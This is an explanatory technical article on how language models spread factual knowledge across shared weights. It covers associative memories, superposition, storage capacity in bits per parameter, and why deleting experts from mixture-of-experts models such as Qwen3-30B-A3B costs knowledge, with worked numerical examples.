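# Why knowledge is spread across a neural network's weights, and why removing experts from mixture-of-experts models degrades them

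## How a language model stores what it learns, and what an expert is

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. What it has learned about grammar, arithmetic or the capital of Australia is stored in its weights, also called parameters. These are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. An engineer with a copy of the model can read every weight but has no obvious way to tell which ones a given fact depends on. This is a problem for anyone who wants to remove a piece of knowledge, or to delete part of the model so that it fits on a smaller computer.

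### The transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a channel through which all the layers communicate, and calls it the residual stream. A plainer name is the "running vector". Each part of a layer reads the running vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back, so what an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it out.

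A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, often called a feed-forward network). Attention moves information between positions. In the text "The capital of Australia is", it can carry information about Australia to the position of "is", where the model has to predict the next word. The MLP then processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the running vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

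The MLP layer matters most here, because researchers think that it holds much of a model's factual knowledge. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it as

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the running vector and K and V are two tables of weights. Each row of K, together with the matching row of V, makes up one neuron. The row of K detects a pattern: the closer x matches it, the larger the neuron's activation, and the function f typically sets negative activations to zero. The row of V is what the neuron writes, scaled by that activation. In the paper's own illustration, a neuron responds to text that describes a period of time and ends with "a", and its output favours the word "while". The layer's output is the sum of what all its neurons write. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*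 (2025) presents this retrieval of stored knowledge as one interpretation of the layer, and an interpretation it remains: the formula would hold whatever the rows contained.

MLP layers also hold most of the weights. If the running vector has d numbers, a standard attention part has 4d² weights and a standard MLP layer has 8d², or two-thirds of the total. In the model that Geva and colleagues examined, d is 1,024, so each layer has about 4.2 million attention weights and 8.4 million MLP weights.

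Training sets all these numbers by repeating one exercise many times. The model receives real text and assigns a probability to each token that came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a correct token with probability 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30 and one with probability 0.5 gives 0.69. For every weight that took part, an algorithm calculates which direction of change would lower the loss and moves the weight slightly in that direction. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Nothing in this loss specifies where a fact should be stored, or that two unrelated facts should use different weights. Networks can even represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, by using directions that overlap slightly (superposition).

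### The mixture-of-experts layer

A dense model uses every weight in every layer to process each token. More weights can hold more knowledge, but they also increase the computation needed for each token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) limited this increase with a layer made of up to thousands of small networks, only a handful of which run at each position in the text. That layer sat between the layers of a recurrent network, an older design. Later designers moved the idea into the transformer, where it replaces the MLP layer. Attention and the running vector work as before.

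The small networks are the experts, and each is an MLP layer in its own right. A small learned component, the router, decides which of them run. In a common version it holds one vector of weights per expert and multiplies the running vector by each, which gives every expert a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The k experts with the largest shares run; the others do no computation for this token. Many models then rescale the winning shares so that they add up to 1 again, and the results are the gate values. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, write the output of the layer as

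h(x) = Σ gₖ(x) fₖ(x)

where fₖ(x) is the output of expert k, gₖ(x) is its gate value, and the sum runs over the chosen experts. (The letter k does double duty in this literature. As a subscript it labels an expert, and in "top-k" it is the number of experts that run.)

This example uses a layer with four experts, two of which run, and a running vector of only two numbers, x = (0.5, 2.0). The scores and outputs below are invented.

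| Expert | Score | Share after softmax | Gate value | Expert's output | Gate value × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0 | not computed | none |
| 2 | 2.48 | 0.48 | 0.6 | (1.0, −2.0) | (0.6, −1.2) |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.12 | 0 | not computed | none |
| 4 | 2.08 | 0.32 | 0.4 | (3.0, 0.5) | (1.2, 0.2) |

Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score, which gives roughly 2, 12, 3 and 8, and divides each result by their total, 25. Experts 2 and 4 have the largest shares, 0.48 and 0.32. Dividing both by their sum, 0.80, gives gate values of 0.6 and 0.4. The layer's output is (0.6 + 1.2, −1.2 + 0.2) = (1.8, −1.0). Adding this to the running vector gives (2.3, 1.0), which goes to the next layer.

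The next layer repeats the procedure with its own router and its own set of experts. Expert 2 in one layer is unrelated to expert 2 in the next. The routers also select experts separately for each token, so a single sentence can pass through many experts.

Since each expert is an MLP layer, its output is a sum over neurons. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, therefore write the mixture-of-experts layer as a sum over experts of sums over neurons. Each neuron contributes the vector it writes, multiplied by its activation and its expert's gate value. An expert is thus a group of neurons that the router can only switch on or off together, which does not imply that the neurons have anything else in common.

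In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) split the experts into smaller ones and ran more of them at a time. Running two of 16 experts allows 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and running eight of the resulting 64 allows more than 4.4 billion combinations with the same amount of computation. The team also added shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router's scores. They reasoned that all kinds of tokens need some common knowledge, and that without shared experts, several experts would each learn a copy of it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps both features but replaces learned routing in its first few layers with a fixed formula that assigns experts by the token's identity alone, regardless of context.

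Training also needs load balancing, which pushes the router to use all the experts about equally. Shazeer and colleagues noticed that routers otherwise come to send most tokens to the same few experts. An expert that gets more tokens learns faster, and so gets still more tokens, while the neglected experts hardly learn at all. Dai and colleagues point out that when the experts are spread over many machines, the other machines also have to wait for those with the popular experts. Designers usually add a penalty to the loss that depends on how evenly the work is divided among the experts, but not on what kind of work each one gets.

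### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the weights it holds, and its active parameters are those it uses for one token. Research on this subject often uses Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose name gives its total ("30B") and active ("A3B") parameters in billions. Qwen, the Alibaba team that released it, puts them more precisely at 30.5 billion and 3.3 billion. Each of the model's 48 layers has 128 experts, 8 of which run for each token, and there are no shared experts.

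From these figures we can estimate where the weights are. The 27.2 billion weights that are inactive for a given token must belong to the idle experts. There are 120 of these in each of the 48 layers, or 5,760 in all, so each expert has about 4.7 million weights. All 6,144 experts together hold about 29 billion weights, some 95% of the model, and the remaining 1.5 billion or so are in attention, the routers and the token vectors. The model runs 384 of its 6,144 experts for each token. Newer models can be sparser still. DeepSeek-V4-Flash activates 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters, under 5%, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026).

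Using only some of the experts for each token saves computation but not memory, because the next token may use any of the experts, so all of them must stay in memory. At two bytes per weight, a common format, Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up about 61 gigabytes, of which a single token uses less than 7. Deleting half the experts would free about 29 gigabytes. Saving memory is the main reason to remove experts, and Lasby and colleagues note that the memory requirement is hardest on people who run models locally or in academic laboratories. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) add in *EMO* that many applications need only a narrow set of abilities, such as writing code, but must still load the entire model.

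Developers may want to remove knowledge from a model for reasons besides saving memory, and these reasons apply to dense models too. Training text contains personal information, and a person may have the right, or at least a good reason, to want it deleted from a model that has learned it. The text also contains material that could help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer system, and a developer might prefer to release a model that lacks this knowledge rather than one that has only learned to refuse questions about it. If each subject occupied a separate part of the network, developers could achieve all three goals by finding the right part and deleting it.

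### Why the name suggests separate subjects

The term "expert" is older than the language models that use it. In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, proposed systems made of many separate networks, each of which learns to handle its own subset of the training cases. Nowlan and Hinton explained in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* that different subtasks interfere with each other when one network has to learn them all, and that separate networks reduce this interference. They tested their system on recognising ten English vowels spoken by 75 men, women and children. By the end of training, it relied almost entirely on one expert for each case. A gating network, the forerunner of the router, chose between the experts. When it received the speaker's identity, the experts divided up the speakers roughly into men, women and children,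 so one could say what each expert was for.

Modern MoE models still use the word "expert", but nearly everything else about the design has changed. The early mixture was the whole model, and it chose between experts once per case. Qwen3-30B-A3B routes every token to eight experts in each of its 48 layers, and combines their results with the outputs of attention and earlier layers. The idea that each expert has its own specialty persists, partly as a design goal. Dai and colleagues wanted each expert to acquire "non-overlapping and focused knowledge", and a survey by Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, states that each expert can specialise in a certain domain, linguistic pattern or modality. Zhou and colleagues observe that the design naturally encourages people to see each expert as a unit of specialisation, and that researchers disagree about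 whether it is one.

### Claims that an experiment could refute

Such a disagreement can be settled only if its terms are defined precisely enough to test. Knowledge of a fact is *localised* if switching off some small set of weights (ablation) removes that knowledge and leaves everything else intact. The experimenter should decide in advance how small the set must be, and should also switch off the same number of randomly chosen weights for comparison. The claim that a particular set holds the fact fails if the model can still produce the fact after the ablation, or if it can no longer produce many unrelated facts.

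*Distributed* storage means that each fact depends on many weights and that each weight serves many facts. Finding a small set of weights that serves only one fact would show that this fact is not distributed. The sharing of weights between facts is a greater obstacle to removing a fact than the number of weights it depends on, because a fact that depended on a million weights could still be removed without damaging anything else if those weights had no other use.

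A model is *modular* if its parts can be removed or used alone with the effect confined to one subject or skill. The term describes a whole model and concerns subjects and skills more than single facts. Wang and colleagues give a test of whether parts can be used alone, which requires a subset of the experts to work by itself for a given domain while all the experts together still make a strong general model. For mathematics, one keeps only the experts most relevant to it and compares the mathematics scores before and after. To test removal, one instead discards the mathematics experts and checks that mathematics suffers and history does not. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, because some of the experts needed for mathematics might also be needed for history.

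Knowing how a model stores single facts does not tell us how it stores whole subjects. All of medicine might occupy ten experts that did nothing else, with each medical fact spread across all ten. That model would be modular even though its facts were not localised. Another model might store each medical fact in a few neurons, but in experts scattered through the network that also contained neurons for law and cookery. Its facts would be localised, but deleting whole experts to remove medicine would also remove knowledge of law and cookery.

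People often confuse where a model stores a fact with where the fact can be switched off. A fact such as "the capital of Australia is Canberra" is stored in the weights that carry the information linking the country to the city. Blocking the attention step that carries information about Australia to the end of the sentence may well stop the model from answering "Canberra", but it leaves the weights that supply the city's name unchanged, so a differently worded question might still bring out the answer. Conversely, if a network holds two copies of a fact, switching off only one of them doesn't change the answer, even though both places store the fact.

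The remaining question is whether a part can be removed without other losses, and answering the other two questions does not settle it. An engineer might know exactly which weights store the fact about Canberra, delete them, and find that the model can no longer name the capital of New Zealand or complete a sentence in French. Losses that nobody tests for go unnoticed, so the engineer would have to test everything else the model could do before.

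## Why training spreads facts over shared weights: theory and toy models

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) described how a network of simple units can store many items in the same connections. In a local representation, each item has its own unit, which makes the network easy to build by hand and easy to read. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The network learns a new item by changing a very large number of connections very slightly. These changes all help the new pattern, so their effects on it add up. Their effects on unrelated patterns are sometimes helpful and sometimes harmful, and mostly cancel out. Because each connection helps to store many items, Hinton and colleagues wrote, it is "impossible to point to a particular place" where the memory of one item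 is stored.

They also saw a benefit in sharing weights. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, the changed weights also make it more likely to infer that gorillas like onions, with no further training. Patterns with no overlap would prevent all interference between items, but also this kind of generalisation.

A small simulation in the same chapter trained a network to link 20 three-letter words to 20 randomly chosen meanings through a middle layer of 20 units. The network had enough middle units to give each word its own, but it learned to spread each word across many units, each of which served many words. After training, it produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words rather than wiping out any single word. In 10,000 tests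 with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of a different word.

Hinton and colleagues then added random noise to all the connections of the middle layer, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and retrained the network on all but a few words. Accuracy on the omitted words recovered too, although the other words gave no clue to their meanings. Every weight helped encode the retrained words, so retraining removed some of the noise from every weight. In a network with one unit per word, the omitted words would not recover this way.

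The chapter assumes that a network has separate modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, and that storage is distributed within each module, not across the whole network. It calls this "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

### Storing facts in one matrix

A single matrix of weights is enough to show how the sharing works. Let each fact be a pair of vectors: a key k for the question ("capital of Australia") and a value v for the answer ("Canberra"). A linear associative memory stores n facts as the sum

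W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a full table of numbers in which every number of v multiplies every number of k. Storing one fact therefore adds something to nearly every entry of W. To read fact j, we multiply W by its key:

W kⱼ = (kⱼ · kⱼ) vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ, where the sum runs over all the other facts i

If the keys have length 1, the first term is vⱼ, the right answer. The second term is interference, the sum of all the other values, each weighted by the overlap between its key and kⱼ. Keys at right angles to each other do not interfere, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d of them, so with more than d facts some keys must overlap. The memory's answer is the candidate value that has the highest dot product with the result.

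Training produces sums of this kind almost automatically. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out that one step of gradient descent gives exactly this W if the loss simply rewards a high score for each right answer. A language model's loss is more complicated, but the form of the update is similar. In any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the gradient from one token is an outer product of the input and a vector of errors. It changes every weight whose corresponding input and error entries are both non-zero, regardless of which other facts already depend on that weight.

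The following example stores three facts in a matrix with only two rows and two columns. The keys are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, and each value is equal to its key:

k₁ = (1, 0), k₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), k₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

| Entry of W | From fact 1 | From fact 2 | From fact 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Upper right | 0 | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Lower left | 0 | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
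| Lower right | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

W is therefore 1.5 times the identity matrix. Reading with k₁ returns (1.5, 0), which scores 1.5 against the first value and −0.75 against each of the others. Reading with either of the other two keys also gives the highest score to the matching value, by the same margin, so the matrix stores all three facts.

Suppose we set the lower-right entry to zero. Reading with k₁ still returns (1.5, 0), so fact 1 is unharmed. But k₂ and k₃ now both return (−0.75, 0), which scores 0.375 against both the second and third values, so the output no longer distinguishes fact 2 from fact 3. No other number in that position would remove one of these two facts and spare the other.

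Setting the upper-left entry to zero gives a more misleading result, because it erases only fact 1 even though no entry held just one fact. Fact 1 disappears because k₁ now returns (0, 0), while facts 2 and 3 still get the highest scores. A third of the entry came from facts 2 and 3, and the margin by which each of them wins has halved, from 2.25 to 1.125. Someone who counted only right and wrong answers would miss this and conclude that the entry held only fact 1.

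### How many facts fit

In a larger matrix with random keys and values, the interference behaves like random noise. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d. When the memory scores a wrong answer, most stored facts each contribute the product of two such overlaps, about 1/d, with a random sign. Over n facts, these contributions add up to roughly √n/d. The right answer scores about 1, so it stands out as long as n is well below d².

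Nichani and colleagues proved a precise version of this. If the keys and values are random and no two keys share a value, a d × d matrix can store about d² associations, up to logarithmic factors. This capacity depends on overlap between the keys. With one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each fact would occupy exactly one entry of W and could be deleted without affecting the others. But only d facts would fit, leaving the other d² − d entries empty.

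Two papers from 2026 found the exact limit for very large d. Barnfield, Kim and Nichani (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that a matrix can store n associations if d² is more than 2n log n, and that no matrix can do so if d² is less. The logarithm is there because each right answer has to beat the luckiest of all its competitors. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same number by studying a simplified problem in which each key has its own set of competing answers. For d = 1,024, the width of the model that Geva and colleagues examined, the formula gives about 49,000 associations, compared with 1,024 for one-hot vectors. That is some 22 weights per association. (At realistic sizes the formula is only approximate, and in the simulations by Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices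 stored somewhat more than it predicts.)

In the plain sum of outer products, the scores of the right answers vary widely, and some are far higher than they need to be. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the matrix that reaches the limit instead raises each right answer's score just above the level that the competing answers reach by chance. In a memory near its limit, a small change to the weights could therefore push many facts below that level at once.

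Nichani and colleagues proved a similar result for a transformer's MLP layers, which add a non-linear step. An MLP with m neurons has 2md weights and can store a number of facts nearly proportional to md. Their proof builds such a network, starting with neurons that detect random patterns. Each neuron outputs a sum of all the facts' values, with each value weighted by how strongly the neuron responds to that fact's key, so every neuron contributes to every fact. The non-linear step reduces interference because it in effect raises the overlap between two keys to a higher power. With the third power, for instance, an overlap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001.

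These theorems establish how much suitable weights could store, but training might not find such weights. Nichani and colleagues therefore trained small memories of both kinds and recorded the most associations each could recall with at least 99% accuracy. That number grew with network size, as the theorems predict. They also showed that no arrangement could do much better, because the weights must hold enough information to specify every answer.

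Another theorem concerns a single transformer layer that must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the matching answer. The layer can do this perfectly if either its attention or its MLP has enough weights to hold the facts, so in theory a model could store its facts in either part or in both. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, a 2025 paper on building such MLPs by formula, reports a trade-off between how many facts an MLP packs into its weights and how easily the rest of the transformer can use them.

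### What separate storage costs

A network can also store facts in specific neurons. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit construction for facts that are triplets, such as ("Jack", "was born in", "Boston"). Each subject, relation and answer has a vector orthogonal to all the others, and each pair of a subject and an answer has its own three neurons. One responds to "Jack" together with the relation and outputs "Boston". The other two recover the relation or the subject when that is the missing element. An engineer could delete a fact by deleting its three neurons, unless another fact has the same subject and answer. If Jack was also educated in Boston, for example, the same neurons store both facts.

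Huang and colleagues chose this design because it made their proofs simpler, and they note that overlapping vectors would need fewer weights. With 1,000 subjects, 1,000 answers and 10 relations, for example, there are 10,000 facts, and vectors at right angles need about 2,000 dimensions. The three neurons for one pair therefore have about 12,000 weights in total. The recipe reserves neurons for all one million possible pairs, which takes 12 billion weights, but even a version that kept only the pairs that occur would use thousands of weights per fact. A linear memory for 10,000 associations needs about 18 weights for each. The comparison is rough because a linear memory handles only one kind of question and the recipe handles three, but that cannot explain a gap of several hundred times. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) states more generally that an MLP's capacity can grow at the best rate information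 theory allows when facts share neurons, but grows more slowly when individual neurons store the facts.

The training loss depends only on the model's predictions, so storing facts separately does not in itself lower it. When weights are scarce, a network that shares them can store more facts and so reach a lower loss. When weights are plentiful, separate storage need not raise the loss, but it doesn't lower it either. The 20-word network of 1986 ended up with a shared arrangement even though it had enough units to give each word its own.

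### Superposition

The capacity theorems assume that the vectors for different things overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, investigated when a network would choose such vectors for itself. They worked with features, meaning properties of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in German". Their artificial inputs were lists of n numbers, one for each feature. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to compress the n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, and then restore them:

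h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the input, h is the compressed version and b is a learned offset. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, weighted more heavily for features the experimenters designated as more important.

When every feature was active all the time, the network gave each of the m most important features its own dimension and ignored the rest. As features became rarer, it began to represent more than m of them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Superposition started with the less important features and spread to the important ones only as features became rarer still. A version of the network without ReLU never used superposition, however rare the features were.

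The triangle from the worked example shows why both rarity and ReLU are necessary. For three equally important, rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is three directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the network reads back 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns this into the correct 1, 0 and 0. When the first two are both active with a value of 1, it reads back 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both come out at half their true strength. If each feature is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of inputs, so the network can represent an extra feature with only occasional errors.

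Elhage and colleagues measure the sharing by calculating the fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself. They divide the squared length of the feature's vector by the sum of the squared overlaps between its direction and every feature's vector, including its own. A feature that shares with no others gets a value of 1. Each of the three features in the triangle gets 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two-thirds of a dimension.

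Language contains many rare features. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with modest public profiles, whom language models learn about even though their names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. They easily removed superposition from their small networks by adding a penalty on activity to the training loss, but the networks then performed worse. They expect that language models would also perform worse without superposition, possibly much worse.

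In some of the experiments, certain features always occurred together, as the terms of a single subject tend to. The network placed these features at right angles where it could, because interference between them would do harm every time they occurred. It let features overlap more readily if they never occurred together. If language models do the same, the knowledge that shares weights with medicine may come from subjects that rarely appear in the same text as medicine, and someone who removed medicine and checked only biology for damage could miss it. This is a guess based on very small networks. Elhage and colleagues think that superposition itself probably carries over to real models, but they are much less sure about the geometry.

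Superposition describes the vectors that pass through a network, but it also affects the weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that if two successive layers both hold features in superposition, the weights between them must be in superposition too. Some of the apparent connections between features are then only side effects of the overlap. Olah and colleagues call the note very preliminary and ask readers to place little confidence in it, though its central point follows the same arithmetic as the associative memory.

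A network can spread features across its neurons without superposition. Suppose it represents m features in m dimensions, with the feature directions at right angles to each other but tilted so that every neuron responds to every feature. Deleting any neuron then damages all the features, but if the directions are known, one feature can still be removed without affecting the others. In superposition, the feature directions overlap, so removing one also removes part of the features that overlap with it.

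The theory that predicts widespread sharing through superposition still allows some features to have neurons of their own. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. At intermediate levels of rarity, many neurons served a single feature, usually one of the most important, while others served several.

### Toy mixture-of-experts models

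In a dense model, a neuron that handles only German grammar is wasted on French text, so it is worthwhile to make it serve other rare purposes too. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model does no computation for idle experts. Elhage and colleagues therefore reasoned in 2022 that dedicated neurons should waste less computation in an MoE model, and that MoE models should have less superposition than dense ones.

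Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the prediction by adding experts and a learned router to the toy network. Each expert compressed and restored the input with its own small matrix. One comparison used 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense network had all 20 dimensions in one block, while the MoE versions divided them among four experts with five dimensions each, ten with two, or twenty with one. The dense network represented the most features per dimension. This ratio fell as the number of experts grew, towards one feature per dimension, where no features need to overlap. Features in different experts could not interfere with each other because they never shared a matrix.

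The prediction held, but the dense network also restored its inputs more accurately than every MoE version, at every level of rarity. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. In this comparison, the networks with less superposition performed somewhat worse, which fits the idea that superposition is useful. Chaudhari and colleagues nevertheless suggest that MoE models might be easier to interpret without any loss of performance.

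Less superposition also does not give each expert a clear role. In another experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with ten experts and a router that chose one expert per input. With ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly, and 387 represented exactly one. The router chose an expert of the latter kind 67% of the time when its feature was the only one active, but only 18% of the time when other features were active too, not far above the 10% expected by chance. Most inputs that contained the feature went to other experts, so deleting the expert that represented it cleanly would not have affected them.

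These networks cannot show whether the experts of a language model specialise in subjects, because their data contained no subjects. Each feature was active independently of the others, whereas in real text legal terms occur together and rarely alongside recipes. A router trained on real text can therefore use groupings that did not exist in the toy data. The toy networks also had only one layer and no attention. Researchers have to examine trained language models to learn what real experts respond to.

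The capacity results are similarly limited because they describe random vectors and arbitrary facts, whereas real facts follow patterns. Someone born in Lyon probably speaks French, so a network need not store the two facts separately. More importantly, a shortage of weights forces a model to share them only if its training text contains more facts than it could store in separate weights. Whether real language models meet this condition depends on how much each weight can hold, which researchers have measured.

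## How many facts the weights hold, and what shrinking a model costs

The amount a weight can hold is usually measured in bits. One bit is enough to pick between two equally likely options, so picking one university out of 300 takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a trained model stores per weight. They trained models on made-up facts, because nobody knows how many facts ordinary web text contains.

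### Counting bits in invented biographies

The data described up to 20 million imaginary people. A program gave each person a random name and random attributes, then wrote these up as a short English biography, choosing from 50 sentence templates for each attribute. Because the attributes were random, a model could not infer one from another and had to store them all.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
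|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Degree subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The model also has to learn which names occur. With 10 million people and 160 million possible names, this takes about 4 more bits per person.

A model may have learned a fact only partly, so Allen-Zhu and Li gave partial credit. For a single attribute, the calculation amounts to

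bits learned = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(1/p)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the right value. For a university, p = 1 earns the full 8.2 bits, p = ½ earns 7.2, and p = 1/300, a blind guess, earns nothing. The sum over all the people, divided by the number of weights, gives the bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, apart from small corrections, no model can reach the same probabilities with fewer bits in its weights.

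They trained GPT-2-type models with 1 million to 500 million weights. When each fact came up 1,000 times in training, usually in different words, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. If the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the model learned nearly all of it. With only 100 exposures per fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. After some extra training on questions about half of the people, the models could also use their stored facts to answer questions about the other half. Accuracy dropped slightly, and only in models at their capacity limit.

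At 2 bits per parameter, storing which university a person attended takes the equivalent of about four weights. In a model whose running vector has 1,024 numbers, a single MLP neuron has 2,048 weights, enough at this density for about 500 such facts. A few facts could still have neurons of their own, but a model near its storage limit has too few neurons to do this for most of them.

Facts need not be stored in the MLP layers. Allen-Zhu and Li trained attention-only models that stored as much per parameter as models with MLP layers after 1,000 exposures to each fact, though they stored less by a factor of more than 1.5 after 100 exposures. They also mention that deleting the last layer of a model near capacity could destroy far more than that layer's share of the knowledge. They give no figures, and the model may have needed the last layer to read out facts stored in earlier ones.

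In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on larger and larger sets of random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They then calculated how much the model shortened a description of the data. This saving grew with the size of the set until it reached a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, a million weights can hold about 5,100 such sequences.

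Neither paper isolates the reason for the difference, but the tasks differ. In the noise experiment, every token counts towards the total, and the model only has to continue a sequence in the exact form it has seen. With the biographies, only names and attributes count, but the weights must also hold the English wording and produce each fact after many different phrasings. The noise models also saw their data more often. Over a million training steps of 2,048 sequences each, a model saw every sequence in a set of 100,000 about 20,000 times. The 2-bit figure is therefore the better guide to usable facts. Both figures describe what training achieved, and a better training method might fit in more.

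### Total or active parameters

An MoE model runs only a few experts for each token, but it can hold many more facts than a dense model with as many weights as it uses per token. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each MLP layer with 32 small experts, one of which ran per token. If the running vector has d numbers, each layer then has 64d² weights in its experts and 4d² in attention, and a token uses 6d² of them, or 8.8%. The model's capacity per parameter, counting every expert, was 1.3 times lower than a dense model's after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 times lower after 100.

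A factor of 1.3 leaves about 1.5 bits per weight in the model, or 17 bits per weight that a single token uses. Each weight had only 16 bits, so the weights used for one token could not have held all the facts, which must have been spread over many experts. The experiment doesn't show how they were divided up, because random biographies have no subjects for experts to specialise in.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for the same pattern in released models. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity and asks about facts such as the founding years of institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li gave it to 93 open-weight models, whose published sizes range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size. Among the 41 MoE models, total parameters accounted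 for 67% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.67) and active parameters for 41%.

The relationship is too loose to say much about any one model. Li's 90% prediction interval spans a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so for a model whose score suggests 100 billion parameters, it runs from 31 billion to 320 billion. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) also found two serious faults in the first version of Li's work: the code scored answers differently from the method in the paper, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting these faults lowered the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li then changed the scoring and removed 89 questions, and the results above come from the revised version.

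One of their objections applies to the comparison between total and active parameters. Most of the MoE models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range lowers R² by itself. Sturb and LawrenceC preferred to compare typical errors in predicting a model's size, which in the first version were a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. Even this comparison may understate the error for active parameters, since numbers in a narrow range are easier to predict. Li's survey favours total parameters, but by an uncertain margin. The biography experiment is stronger evidence because its dense and MoE models learned the same kind of facts under the same conditions.

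### What deleting half the experts would have to cost

If the facts occupy all the experts, we can estimate the minimum loss from deleting some of them. At 1.5 bits per parameter, the 30.5 billion weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B could hold about 46 billion bits, equivalent to nearly a billion of the invented biographies. Deleting half the experts removes 14.5 billion weights and leaves room for 24 billion bits. If the model was full, it would lose at least 22 billion bits, or 48% of its facts, no matter which experts were deleted or how the rest were retrained. A different number of bits per parameter would change these amounts but not the percentage.

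If the model held only 20 billion bits, the remaining weights would have room for all of them, but facts stored in the deleted experts would still be lost unless other weights held a copy or further training restored them. The capacity calculation therefore gives only the minimum loss, which depends on how full the model was.

Estimates of how much knowledge there is to store differ widely. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, and that 7 billion parameters could hold it. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

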